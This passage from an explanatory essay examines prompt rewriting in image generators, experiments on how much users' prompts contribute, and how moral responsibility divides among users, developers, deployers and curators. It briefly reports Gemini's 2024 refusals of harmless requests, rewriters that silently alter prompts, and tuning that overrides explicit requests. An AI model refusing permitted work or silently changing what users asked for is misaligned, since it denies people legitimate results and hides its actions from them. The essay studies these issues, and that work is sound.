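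The rewriter deliberately removes unsafe content from a prompt before passing it to the generator, and the Boogu team notes that the pictures may then match the literal request less well. A deployer can have good reasons for this, especially if a picture would harm the person it shows. But if the rewriter alters a prompt silently, the user may think the model misunderstood, whereas users can see that a rule exists when a service rejects their prompt, as NightCafe did with Zweig's.

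A rewriter also has to suit its generator, because models trained on different styles of caption work best with different styles of prompt. The Boogu team warns that a rewriter made for one model can make another model's pictures worse. The same two-word prompt can therefore reach two generators as quite different descriptions, so anyone comparing the pictures is also comparing the rewriters.

Whether users can see or stop the rewriting depends on the product. The Boogu team has released its code, so anyone who runs the model can inspect the rewriter or leave it out. FLUX.2 offers optional prompt expansion. OpenAI's API returned DALL-E 3's revised prompt with the image, but had no setting to turn the revision off. Simonen and colleagues could not rule out that hidden rewriting had influenced their Midjourney results.

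The least intrusive remedy would be to show users the rewritten prompt before generating the picture. A teacher who reads "dark navy chalkboard" can delete it if the poster has to be cheap to print. Most users would probably accept the prompt unchanged, since people tend to keep defaults, and some would find the extra step annoying. A deployer could instead display the prompt beside the finished picture, with a button to edit it and try again.

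## What the user's prompt contributes

Deployers can rewrite a user's prompt, but users also revise their own prompts and learn from the pictures they get back. Researchers can measure how much the prompt matters by running different prompts on the same model, or the same prompts on different models.

### Running the same prompts on two models

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they ran in December 2023. They gave each of 1,893 people one of 15 target pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible with an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus another $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth.

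The team randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without the user being told. They generated ten pictures from each prompt and averaged the pictures' CLIP similarity to the target. People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, although nobody had told them which model they were using.

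The team ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to separate the model's effect from the prompts'. The table gives average similarity compared with DALL-E 2 users' own results.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues divide the total gain, ΔQ, into a model effect and a prompting effect. Leaving out their symbol for the user's skill, which stays constant, the formula is

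ΔQ = [Q(θ₂, x₁) − Q(θ₁, x₁)] + [Q(θ₂, x₂) − Q(θ₂, x₁)]

Here Q is the quality of the result, θ₁ and θ₂ are the old and new models, and x₁ and x₂ are the prompts people write for each. The first bracket is the gain from running old prompts on the new model, 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The second is the further gain from changing the prompts, 0.0079, or 48%. The team estimated each effect separately, so the two don't add up exactly to the total.

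GPT-4's rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the newer model, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. It often added details that weren't in the target picture. GPT-4 also rewrote some prompts in the group that wasn't meant to have rewriting, because the team could only instruct it to leave those prompts alone.

The 48% is a share of the improvement between two models. A company could use it to estimate how much of that improvement it would miss if it upgraded to DALL-E 3 but its staff kept using their old prompts for this kind of task. It doesn't measure how much of a picture's appearance users determined, or their share of its authorship.

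### Why the shares depend on how one counts

Suppose a textbook editor wants a picture of a botanist with ten particular features, including her age, her wheelchair and the orchid in her hand. The editor tries three prompts on an old model and a new one and counts how many of the features appear.

| Prompt | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| "A botanist" | 2 | 4 |
| "An older woman botanist in a greenhouse" | 3 | 7 |
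| A description of all ten features | 3 | 9 |

Moving from the shortest prompt on the old model to the longest prompt on the new one adds seven features. Changing the model first adds two features and then changing the prompt adds five, so the prompt gets 71% of the credit. Changing the prompt first adds one feature and then changing the model adds six, so the prompt gets 14%. The order matters because the long prompt adds many more features when the model can follow it.

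The prompt's share of the credit also depends on the starting point. If the editor had begun with the middle prompt, the total gain would have been six features. Changing the model first would have added four, and then changing the prompt would have added two. The prompt would therefore get 33% of the credit instead of 71%, even though the final picture is the same.

The experiment's figures also depend on whether the prompts or the model are counted first. On DALL-E 2, the newer prompts raised similarity by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. Counting the prompts first therefore gives them about 12% of the gain and the model 88%. Averaging the two orders, known as the Shapley value, gives the prompts about 30%. This average treats prompt and model evenly, which is a convention rather than an experimental finding.

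Dividing the credit for a whole picture is harder still. In a simplified theory of prompting, Jahani and colleagues use the formula

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort put into prompts. Because the three are multiplied together, quality falls to zero if either capacity or effort does. Starting from nothing, whichever of the two one adds last gets all the credit.

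The choice of baseline can also hide users' work. *Boogu-Image-0.1* recommends comparing image models by giving each one prompts adapted to it, which is a sensible way to find out what each model can do. But in the DALL-E experiment, this method would credit the whole 0.0164 gain to the newer model, including the part that came from users changing their prompts.

### Measuring what a prompt adds to a text

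For text, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that doesn't compare two models. It starts from how surprising a text y would be without the user's input x, and calculates how much of that surprise the input removes:

human contribution = [log P(y | x) − log P(y)] / [−log P(y)]

If a paragraph contains 200 bits of information without the prompt and 150 bits once the prompt is known, the user's contribution by one measure is 50/200, or 25%. In two examples from real chatbot conversations, the contribution was 92.86% for a request to edit an existing text and 16.14% for a piece of creative writing. When people judged which of two texts had the greater human contribution, they agreed with the measure in about 96% of 1,500 pairs, though the study included only pairs whose scores differed clearly.

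The measure depends on the model's defaults. Suppose a model makes the botanist in a story a man 90% of the time. A user who asks for a man adds only 0.15 bits on that point, while one who asks for a woman adds 3.3 bits. This is a reasonable measure of how far the prompt changed the result but a poor measure of choice, because the first user may have thought about the botanist's sex just as carefully as the second.

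Xie and colleagues warn that information is not the same as creativity or authorship. For example, a user who pastes in someone else's poem for polishing would score highly. They also note that the method may not apply directly to pictures.

### Other tasks and newer models

In mid-2025 Jahani and colleagues repeated their experiment with a more open task. They asked 1,857 people to design logos from short briefs, including one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. This time the better model accounted for about 93% of the gain. Changes to the prompts accounted for the other 7%, which was not statistically significant. Automatically rewriting the prompts made no significant difference either.

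One possible reason is that the briefs already listed the objects to include, so even a basic prompt contained the essentials. Another is that the logos did not have to match an exact target, so the rewriter's additions could not pull them away from one. But the result depends heavily on the judge, a small language model called GPT-4.1 nano, which made nearly 21 million comparisons between logos. When the team asked people to compare some of the logos, those people often disagreed with one another, so there was no stable human verdict to check the model's against.

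The second experiment used the same two image models, which date from 2022 and 2023. Studies of newer models have different designs, but they suggest that a prompt that works well on one model can often work well on another. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes software that searches for a prompt to reproduce a given picture. Prompts the software optimised for FLUX-2-Klein also beat the baseline prompts on two versions of Stable Diffusion. However, prompts that users wrote for DALL-E 3 brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, perhaps because DALL-E 2 was too weak to follow the extra detail.

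*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Attempts to adapt the system's prompt, both by hand and automatically, produced no version that was clearly better than the original.

A better prompt can also come from a language model rather than the user. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) kept the image generator Qwen-Image unchanged and further trained only the language model that wrote its prompts, and the pictures improved. In an experiment that compared only the final prompts, this improvement would appear as a prompting effect, even though the user might have typed the same few words each time.

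### What users can reach by trying again

A user can be disappointed because the model can't draw the picture she wants, or because she can't get the model to draw it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two:

total gap = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

Suppose an editor's ideal picture scores 10, the best picture the model could produce scores 9, and the picture she ends up with scores 6. The producibility gap is the difference between her ideal and the model's best, which is 1. The steerability gap is the difference between the model's best and the picture she ends up with, which is 3.

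To measure steerability alone, the team had ten image models generate target pictures, then asked people to reproduce each one with the model that had made it. The 277 participants had five attempts per picture. Raters found the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. Poor descriptions were only part of the problem, since in 54% of first attempts raters thought the user's prompt described the target better than the picture the model produced from it.

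Revising the prompt helped only modestly. The fifth picture was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean revising made no difference. The team then had a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the target or any result. With the same number of attempts, these rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement people made between their first and best pictures, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87%. Much of the benefit of iteration therefore seems to come from having more pictures to choose from rather than from learning how the model works.

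Choosing among a model's pictures gives users control only over features that the model produces fairly often. If one in ten of the botanists it draws is a woman, a set of four pictures, each showing one botanist, includes at least one woman 34% of the time, and ten sets include one 98.5% of the time. If a feature appears in one picture in a thousand, even a hundred sets include it only a third of the time. Adding "woman" to the prompt is much faster, provided the model responds to the word.

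When a visual feature is hard to put into words, choosing between images can work better than rewriting the prompt. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4. One group revised their prompts, while another repeatedly chose between their current image and two variations. When the researchers had trained the system to suggest useful variations, people who chose improved more than twice as much on average as those who rewrote. The method changes the model's internal numbers during generation, so users of a closed product can use it only if the deployer builds it in.

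Five text models were hard to steer as well. People tried to get a model to turn one headline into a target headline without using the target's new words in their prompts. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt was no more reliably close to the target than the first. Outside an experiment, a user who dislikes a headline can edit it directly, but few people can repaint a face in a generated image.

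### Other ways to change the picture

Many image tools offer more than a text box, although each kind of control suits some users better than others.

| Means | What the user can change | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and choosing | Features the model can name or often draws | Time, and sometimes a fee per picture |
| Reference image | A pose, layout or look that is hard to describe | A suitable picture and a product that accepts it |
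| Editing | One part of a picture, such as the orchid | An editing tool, and drawing skill for work by hand |
| Training an add-on | A subject or style the model draws badly | An open model, example pictures, computing power and some technical knowledge |
| Running an open model | Guidance scale, seed, system prompt and rewriter | Suitable hardware and the ability to set it up |

Reference images and editing tools let a user get around some of the limits that captions impose. The user can upload a sketch of the botanist's posture instead of describing it, or replace a rose with an orchid without changing the rest of the picture. The deployer still decides whether the product offers these tools and which uploads it accepts.

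An add-on file, or LoRA, can teach an open model something new at a much lower cost than retraining it. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the add-on leaves W unchanged and stores a correction as the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. The add-on then stores 16,000 numbers instead of the million in W. Someone who finds that a model draws wheelchairs badly could collect good photographs, caption them and train an add-on. Unlike rewording a prompt, this can narrow the producibility gap.

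In Akrich's terms, a screen that offers four pictures casts the user as someone who chooses. A user who requests four more keeps that role, but one who trains an add-on becomes a curator. If all the photographs used to train the add-on show young women, people who download it may get young women whenever they ask for a botanist in a wheelchair, without knowing why.

### Directing the model or settling for what it offers

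Some people see skilled prompting as a form of direction, like an art director's work with an illustrator. If they are right, people trained to analyse pictures should be better at it. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists with 49 other people of similar education. Both groups wrote prompts of up to 30 words, first to copy four pictures and then to make something as different as possible from four others. Each time, they picked the best of four results.

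The artists did better at both tasks, even after the researchers accounted for their greater experience with AI. The differences were small, about 0.03 in CLIP similarity for copying and 0.02 for making something different. Artists were no better at choosing among the results, but the four pictures were usually so similar that the choice made little difference. People also had just two minutes per prompt and could not revise it, so skill probably mattered less than it would in an artist's ordinary work.

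GPT-4o, given much the same instructions, copied pictures as well as the artists did and did better than the artists' average at making different ones. Artists made the best individual pictures, and GPT-4o's were less varied. A language model can therefore do some of this work, but that doesn't mean the artists contributed nothing when they did it themselves.

Experience may help most when users get no assistance. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), when people wrote prompts unaided, those who used image generators at least weekly rated how well the picture matched their intention at 19.7 on average, while less frequent users rated it at 17.6. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). With a system that helped people work out what to ask for, both groups gave ratings of about 21.8.

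The opposing view is that users mostly choose among what a model offers and adjust their wishes to it. In *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI*, Lotte Philipsen describes asking Midjourney for scholars at a conference in Iceland. She liked one of the four pictures and, as she looked at it, began to imagine the people in it as friendly colleagues going for a drink. She had typed only the subject and the place, and the rest of the story came from the picture. In an essay for Bocconi University, Chiara Plizzari adds that people may leave out ideas they can't easily put into words, so those ideas never reach a picture.

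*An Intent of Collaboration* (Lin, Heij and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both views. Three design students spent two months in autumn 2023 making textiles with advice from Google's chatbot Bard. They expected a creative partner, but became frustrated and felt they were losing control of their work. They regained control by examining how they worked, learning what Bard could do and giving it a different role, sometimes only that of a technician. They adapted to the tool partly so that they could direct it. The students also co-wrote the study and scored their sense of control more than a year later, so memory may have shaped the result.

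Experiments that give everyone a target picture can't settle the dispute, because they fix in advance what people want. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users outside the laboratory can change their requests after seeing what works. Suppose a generator succeeds with 90% of requests for a botanist in a greenhouse and 30% of requests for a botanist in a wheelchair. If users make the two requests equally often, it succeeds 60% of the time. If they learn to make the wheelchair request only one time in ten, its success rate rises to 84%, although it has not become any better at drawing wheelchairs. A developer tracking that rate would think the product had improved. Users may also keep avoiding the request after a new model can fulfil it.

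Users who change their minds about a picture while prompting may have found a better idea, as illustrators do while they draw, or they may have settled for less. To find out which, a researcher could ask users to describe the picture they want before they see any results, and pay an illustrator to draw it. After the users chose a generated picture, the researcher could let them swap it for the drawing. Those who swapped had probably settled for what the generator could do. Those who kept the generated picture may have come to prefer it, though long use of such tools could have changed their taste.

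## How to divide moral responsibility

Jahani and colleagues found that changes in users' prompts accounted for about half of the improvement in similarity scores between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done instead and what they owed to others. Similarity scores don't measure these, so the result doesn't show that users deserve half the blame when a picture from DALL-E 3 harms someone.

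### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue about responsibility for generated pictures often mean different things by the word. In the causal sense, even a random seed can be responsible for a picture of a male botanist. Responsibility can also mean blame, which requires a person who did something wrong. It can mean a duty to prevent or repair a harm, or credit for a good result.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) considers a person responsible for an action if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or if others may rightly resent, censure, thank or praise her for it. People are often responsible in one sense but not the other. A publisher that prints a misleading picture should correct it in the next edition, even if nobody on its staff was careless.

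Blame isn't a fixed amount that people share out. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is as much to blame as she would have been alone. But they have to split the compensation, because the swimmer's family should receive it only once.

### When blame is fair

Most accounts of blame include some version of four conditions:

1. Contribution: the person helped to bring the result about, or failed to do something that would have prevented it.
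2. Control: the person could influence whether it happened.
3. Foresight: the person knew that it might happen, or would have known with reasonable care.
4. Alternative: the person could have acted differently at a cost that others can fairly expect her to bear.

The words "with reasonable care" extend the condition to negligence. Matthias's own version is stricter, because it requires the person to know the particular facts surrounding her action. A foreseeable by-product of a developer's choice can meet the looser condition even if nobody at the company thought of it.

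With ordinary machines, usually one person meets the conditions for responsibility. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In his view, an operating manual transfers control to the user by listing what the machine will do. An image generator with an empty text box has hardly any such manual, and nothing on the screen indicates that the prompt "a botanist" will usually produce a man.

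### Three test cases

The following cases are invented, but each resembles something that image generators do or that people do with them.

In the case of the vague prompt, a textbook editor types "a botanist", receives four pictures of bearded white men and prints one of them.

In the case of the fake photograph, a man with a grudge against the botanist Njeri Mwangi uploads her portrait, asks for a realistic picture of her taking a bribe and posts the result.

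Suppose an editor asks an image generator for a stern botanist of seventy in harsh light. The developer has tuned the generator on ratings that favour attractive faces, and it returns a smiling woman of about thirty in soft light.

### The user asked for it

A simple rule would hold the user responsible, because without the prompt there would be no picture. Matthias describes a similar tradition for machines, in which the operator is responsible for the consequences as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified.

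This rule works well for the fake photograph, because the man contributed to the picture, controlled what he asked for, knew what the picture would show and could easily have done nothing. But it gives an absurd result for the overridden request, because the editor got the opposite of what she asked for.

Responsibility is harder to divide when the prompt is vague. The editor could have asked for a woman, but a first picture of a man gives her little reason to think of it, since a model that drew men and women equally often would also produce a man half the time. She has a better chance to notice a pattern when she publishes the pictures. If all forty generated scientists in her book are men, she can see that without knowing anything about the model. It is therefore more reasonable to hold users responsible for what they publish than for everything a prompt returns.

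Users also have duties when they write prompts. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that a prompt to a text model carries the user's values and assumptions. Someone who asks for an "objective" analysis showing that stricter migration controls improve social cohesion has already chosen the conclusion. If she then presents the answer as impartial evidence, she deceives her readers, whatever the model contributed. Germani and Spitale want users to ask for competing views, check sources, and avoid making a model falsely appear to be an expert. But they accept that no prompt can fully make up for training data that leaves out some groups.

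The design of a product can make users less careful. In *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), Klenk points out that people tend to experience the outputs of generative systems as if someone had meant them, and may defer to a chatbot as they would to a colleague. That tendency makes an editor's lapse easier to understand, and it gives the deployer, which designed the conversation to feel that way, a reason to warn her.

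### Only the developer could see it coming

A developer can learn things about a model that a single user can't. It can run the prompt "a botanist" a thousand times before releasing the model. If 900 of the pictures show men, the true rate very probably lies between 88% and 92%. The developer can also change the rate by balancing the data, tuning the model differently or adding instructions. In the case of the vague prompt, the developer therefore meets the conditions for blame much more clearly than the editor does.

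Even FairPro's tailored system prompts left most of the skew in place. A developer can be to blame for not trying an easy remedy, but not for skew that no known remedy can remove. No default is neutral, because any ratio of men to women will look wrong to someone. The fair complaint against a developer is that it never checked its default or can't give a good reason for keeping it.

People other than the developer can also act. Deployers write system prompts, hobbyists retrain released models, and outside researchers discover many of the patterns in a model's output. A developer can't recall a model's parameters after releasing them, but it chose to release them and could have considered beforehand what people would do with them.

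Holding the developer alone responsible works badly for the fake photograph. The developer could foresee that some users would try to make such pictures, so it should have taken reasonable precautions, such as refusing to put a recognisable private person into a scene of crime. If it took none, it is to blame for that. But the man is no less to blame, just as an unlocked door does not make a thief less guilty. A developer responsible for everything its users did would also have a strong incentive to refuse harmless requests, as Gemini did in 2024.

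When tuning overrides a user's request, the developer is the obvious party to ask for an explanation. It decided to tune the generator on ratings, chose the raters and set the strength of the tuning. It could also have tested whether the tuned model still drew old and stern faces when prompted to. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test from outside the companies.

### Dividing responsibility by role

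Under a third approach, each person is responsible for the duties of their own role. Curators should document what they collected and removed. Developers should test the model, deployers should tell users about rewriting and handle complaints, and users should check what they publish. Germani and Spitale similarly spread responsibility across users, developers, institutions and societies.

Unlike the first two approaches, this one lets us blame several people for different failings in a single case. Its weakness is that nobody has spelled out most of the duties each role carries. A developer may expect the deployer to filter harmful requests, while the deployer expects the developer to have trained the model to refuse them.

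The chatbot platform Character.AI adds another party, the users who write the characters that other users talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform, along with descriptions of its characters, and found no clear consensus on whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting was responsible for unwanted replies. The creator may have written only a greeting and a short description, which the platform's model turns into a conversation.

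### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson studied a similar difficulty in government, where many officials contribute to each decision. In "The Moral Responsibility of Many Hands" (1987), he prefers to examine each person's contribution and ask whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming the whole group, because that treats an official who objected like one who pushed the policy through. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. An engineer who ignored a known bias therefore can't defend herself by saying that any of her colleagues would have ignored it too.

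Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the problem of many hands to computing and identified three other barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. All three have counterparts in generative AI. For example, a company spokesman who says that a model "learned it from the internet" is blaming the computer, even though someone at the company chose which parts of the internet to use.

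Moral responsibility is hard to divide when many people contribute to a harm, and also when an unexpected combination of factors causes it. Reinhart (2022) distinguishes these two problems in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*. Suppose 20% of the available pictures of botanists show someone over sixty, and an aesthetic filter, preference tuning and a prompt rewriter each reduce the odds of an older botanist by 30%. Any one alone would lower the share to about 15%, which the people in charge might consider tolerable. All three together would lower it to about 8%.

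Nobody working on a single stage would see the full reduction, so someone must be responsible for measuring the finished product. The organisation that puts the parts together is best placed to do this. If it never measures the product, it can't excuse itself by saying that each part seemed harmless.

### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

Matthias argues that for some machines no one meets the conditions for blame. He imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The executive did nothing wrong. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust. He thinks society won't give up such machines and so faces what he calls a responsibility gap.

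His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. Most image generators don't, so the developer can test the same model the editor will use. Products with personalization, such as Midjourney, are more like the lift.

Matthias argues in a footnote that a manufacturer's ability to predict errors statistically doesn't help settle who is responsible, because statistics can't guarantee against a particular error. That is right about a single delay or a single picture, but the usual complaint about male botanists concerns the pattern across many pictures. A developer whose model draws men 90% of the time knows that 10,000 requests will produce about 9,000 men, though not which requests will do so. Similarly, drug companies can't tell which patient will suffer a known side effect, but people still expect them to warn everyone.

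Another reply traces responsibility back to an earlier decision, such as selling the machine. Matthias partly accepts this, writing in another note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't properly describe the dangers. He thinks this is a separate question from who is responsible for the delay. For image generators, that separate question is often more important, because a developer that discloses its model's tendencies gives users a chance to correct for them.

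Even when nobody is to blame for an accident, the victim can still get help. Matthias himself notes that society can spread the cost of such accidents through taxes or insurance.

These replies don't close the gap completely. Suppose a newspaper asks for an illustration of an imaginary official taking a bribe, and by chance the face closely resembles that of a real accountant in another country. Nobody involved could reasonably have known. The newspaper should remove the picture once the accountant complains, but it would be unfair to blame anyone for making it.

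### Shared duties for the future

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, developed an account of responsibility for harms that arise even when most people follow accepted rules. Her best-known example is clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers look for low prices, retailers seek cheap suppliers, and factory owners cut costs, so workers suffer. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a duty to help change it. The duty concerns future action and does not imply guilt, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

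How much each person should do depends on four things: power over the process, the privilege of benefiting from it, an interest in changing it, and the ability to act collectively. A large developer has the most power over how models draw botanists. Publishers benefit from cheap pictures. Although women botanists are the people harmed, Young would include them among those who share the duty because they have an interest in change. Professional associations of publishers or botanists already have members and meetings, so they could demand test results from developers more effectively than a single editor could.

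Young keeps ordinary blame for identifiable wrongdoers, so her account doesn't excuse the man who faked the photograph. On her account, others should also help make such fakes harder to produce and spread.

In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who never incur guilt for neglecting a shared duty can put it off forever. She thinks others may blame someone who had a duty last year and did nothing. This seems right for a developer that leaves a known, fixable bias in place through several releases.

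### The cases compared

| Position | Vague prompt | Fake photograph | Overridden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers | The editor, for not being specific | The man who asked for it | The editor, although she asked for something else |
| The developer answers | The developer | The developer, for making it possible | The developer |
| Each role answers for its own duties | The developer for the pattern, the editor for what she prints | The man, plus any company that omitted reasonable safeguards | The developer for the tuning, the deployer for any failure to disclose the problem |
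| No one fully answers | Nobody for the particular picture | The man | Nobody, if testing could not have revealed the problem |
| Shared duties (Young) | All who contribute, mainly those with power over the model | The man is to blame, and others should help prevent more fakes | All who contribute, mainly the developer |

The positions agree most about the fake photograph. Only someone who held the developer solely responsible would excuse the man, and hardly anyone would defend excusing him. The positions also mostly agree that the editor who made an explicit request is not to blame for the generator's failure to follow it. She would become responsible if she printed the smiling thirty-year-old as a portrait of someone aged seventy.

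The vague prompt is the disputed case, and much of the dispute disappears once we separate responsibility for a single picture from responsibility for the pattern across many pictures. Matthias can be right that nobody is to blame for this bearded man, and a critic can also be right that the developer should have tested the model and corrected its default. For ordinary products with fixed models, dividing responsibility by role fits the three cases best, provided that the developer or deployer has an explicit duty to examine the combined result. Young's account is most useful when a remedy requires companies to cooperate, for example on shared standards for describing people in captions.

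### Curators, volunteers and raters

Curators influence many outputs, but most could foresee very little. The dpchallenge.com members whose contest votes helped train LAION's aesthetic predictor influenced Stable Diffusion's style, but they couldn't have known they would and had no say in it. The same is true of Wikipedia's editors, who indirectly influenced CLIP, and of people who wrote alt text for blind readers. None of them deserves blame when a model produces a stereotyped image of a botanist.

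The AI enthusiasts who rated generated pictures for the same predictor, by contrast, could guess that someone might use their ratings to build other models. But each gave an honest opinion, and no volunteer could see how few people supplied most of the ratings. Whoever combined the ratings could see this, and decided to use them as a general measure of beauty.

Paid raters have a duty to judge carefully. But raters who follow instructions to reward beauty aren't to blame if a tuned generator can no longer make ugly images on request. The people who wrote the instructions chose what to measure, and only they could check how that choice affected the model.

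Volunteers who publish a dataset have more control than those who contribute to it. LAION's warning about its raw data shows that the team foresaw some of the dangers, and the team could have checked the links against existing lists of child abuse images before releasing them. It may be fair to expect less time from unpaid volunteers, but they still have a duty to take basic precautions before giving the public something dangerous. LAION later withdrew and revised the dataset, and a curator can owe such repairs whether or not the original release was blameworthy.

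What curators can foresee also changes over time. In early 2022, few people had seen a public image generator trained on web data. Someone who publishes a large set of captioned photographs in 2026 should expect developers to train commercial models on it, and can document which people and places the set lacks. A developer that ignores such a warning bears more of the blame.

### Less credit for good pictures, full blame for bad ones

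Users may face different standards for good and bad results. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), start from the traditional ideas that a person can be to blame for a bad result through carelessness alone, but deserves credit for a good one only by contributing effort, talent or some sacrifice. A generative model reduces the effort a good result requires, and therefore the credit, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. An editor who types two words therefore deserves little praise for a beautiful orchid in the resulting picture, but she is still to blame if she carelessly prints a caption that misidentifies it.

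Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to create "achievement gaps", where people's work produces useful results that nobody can claim as an achievement. A professional who once wrote reports might instead check a model's reports, and be noticed mainly when she misses a mistake.

A manager who signs a report that an employee wrote also gets blamed for its errors and deserves little credit for its style, so one can object that little of this is specific to AI. But the employee deserves credit for the style, whereas a model can't deserve any. Some of the credit for a generated picture might go to the developer or to the artists whose work is in the training data, but they weren't trying to make that particular picture.

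Another objection is that effort is a poor measure of achievement. A photographer may need only a fraction of a second to take a great picture, and people praise her eye for it. A user who rejects two hundred pictures and recognises the right one may deserve credit for judgment, even if her prompt was short. Porsdam Mann and colleagues can accept this, since they count talent as well as effort. Their asymmetry then applies only to people who use a model with little skill or care.

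Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public thinks this way. Between July and September 2023, they surveyed people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore and analysed 1,802 responses. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post unaided, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing, and the post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

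The table shows how the ratings for the two kinds of model differed from those for unaided writing.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled its comparison group.

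Using a standard model lowered credit in all three countries but did not significantly lower blame in any of them, which fits the asymmetry between credit and blame. British participants blamed Robin more for using a model at all. The American increase of 5.5 points lost significance only after correction for multiple comparisons, so there may be a small effect there too.

In every group, blame for the harmful post was also higher than credit for the useful one. This is weaker evidence because, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, a rating of 60 for blame may not mean the same as a rating of 60 for credit. Comparing each rating with the corresponding rating for unaided writing avoids this problem.

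Personalising the model restored much of Robin's credit. Some participants explained that the model drew on Robin's earlier work. A similar argument might apply to an illustrator who trains an add-on file on her own drawings, although the study covered only text.

The experiment is also limited evidence about skilled prompting, since Robin entered only a few short prompts and barely read the result. Readers might reasonably judge differently if Robin had spent a week revising the post. And the experiment measured what people believe about credit, which can't settle whether they are right.

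### Whom the public holds responsible

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, nearly all in August 2025. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot and, at the end, answered an open question about who "should address the potential harms that could arise from Generative AI technology". The researchers sorted the answers into groups, and one answer could belong to several.

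| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Regulators and government bodies | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

In addition, 29.5% thought no single group should do it alone. Participants often considered the companies both the most responsible and the best able to act, and one explained, "They built it." They wanted governments to make sure the companies acted. Those who mentioned users mostly wanted them to check outputs and think critically, and some added that users would need better information to do so.

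The question was about future duties, so the answers don't show whom people would blame for a particular picture. Two of the scenarios resemble the test cases. In one, the chatbot writes character descriptions with racist stereotypes, and in the other it keeps describing a female doctor although the user repeatedly asks for a man. But everyone was asked the same question about responsibility, and it referred to generative AI in general.

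The sample also had more experience with ChatGPT than the American public. Li and colleagues recruited it to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity, but 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey from the same year. Participants readily mentioned errors that users can see, such as invented facts, but rarely mentioned how developers collect data. People who don't know that curators exist are unlikely to name them when answering an open question.

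Earlier surveys cited by Li and colleagues gave different results. David and co-authors found that American adults assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. Lima and co-authors found that people mostly blamed developers or users for harm that algorithms had caused.

Whom people blame also depends on the setting. According to research that Kieserman and colleagues review, people may hold a company responsible when its customer-service chatbot misbehaves, because they see the chatbot as part of the service. After users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages in 2016, some people publicly blamed the users or Tay itself. A survey about image generators would therefore need to describe a specific picture and product, and ask separately who was to blame and who should put it right.

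## How contracts, courts and regulators divide responsibility

Few of the people Li and colleagues surveyed expected users to address the harms of generative AI. Yet the terms users accept when they open an account make them responsible for everything a model gives them. Courts and regulators divide responsibility differently, based on who controlled the output, who knew or should have known of a problem, who profited, and who agreed to what in a contract.

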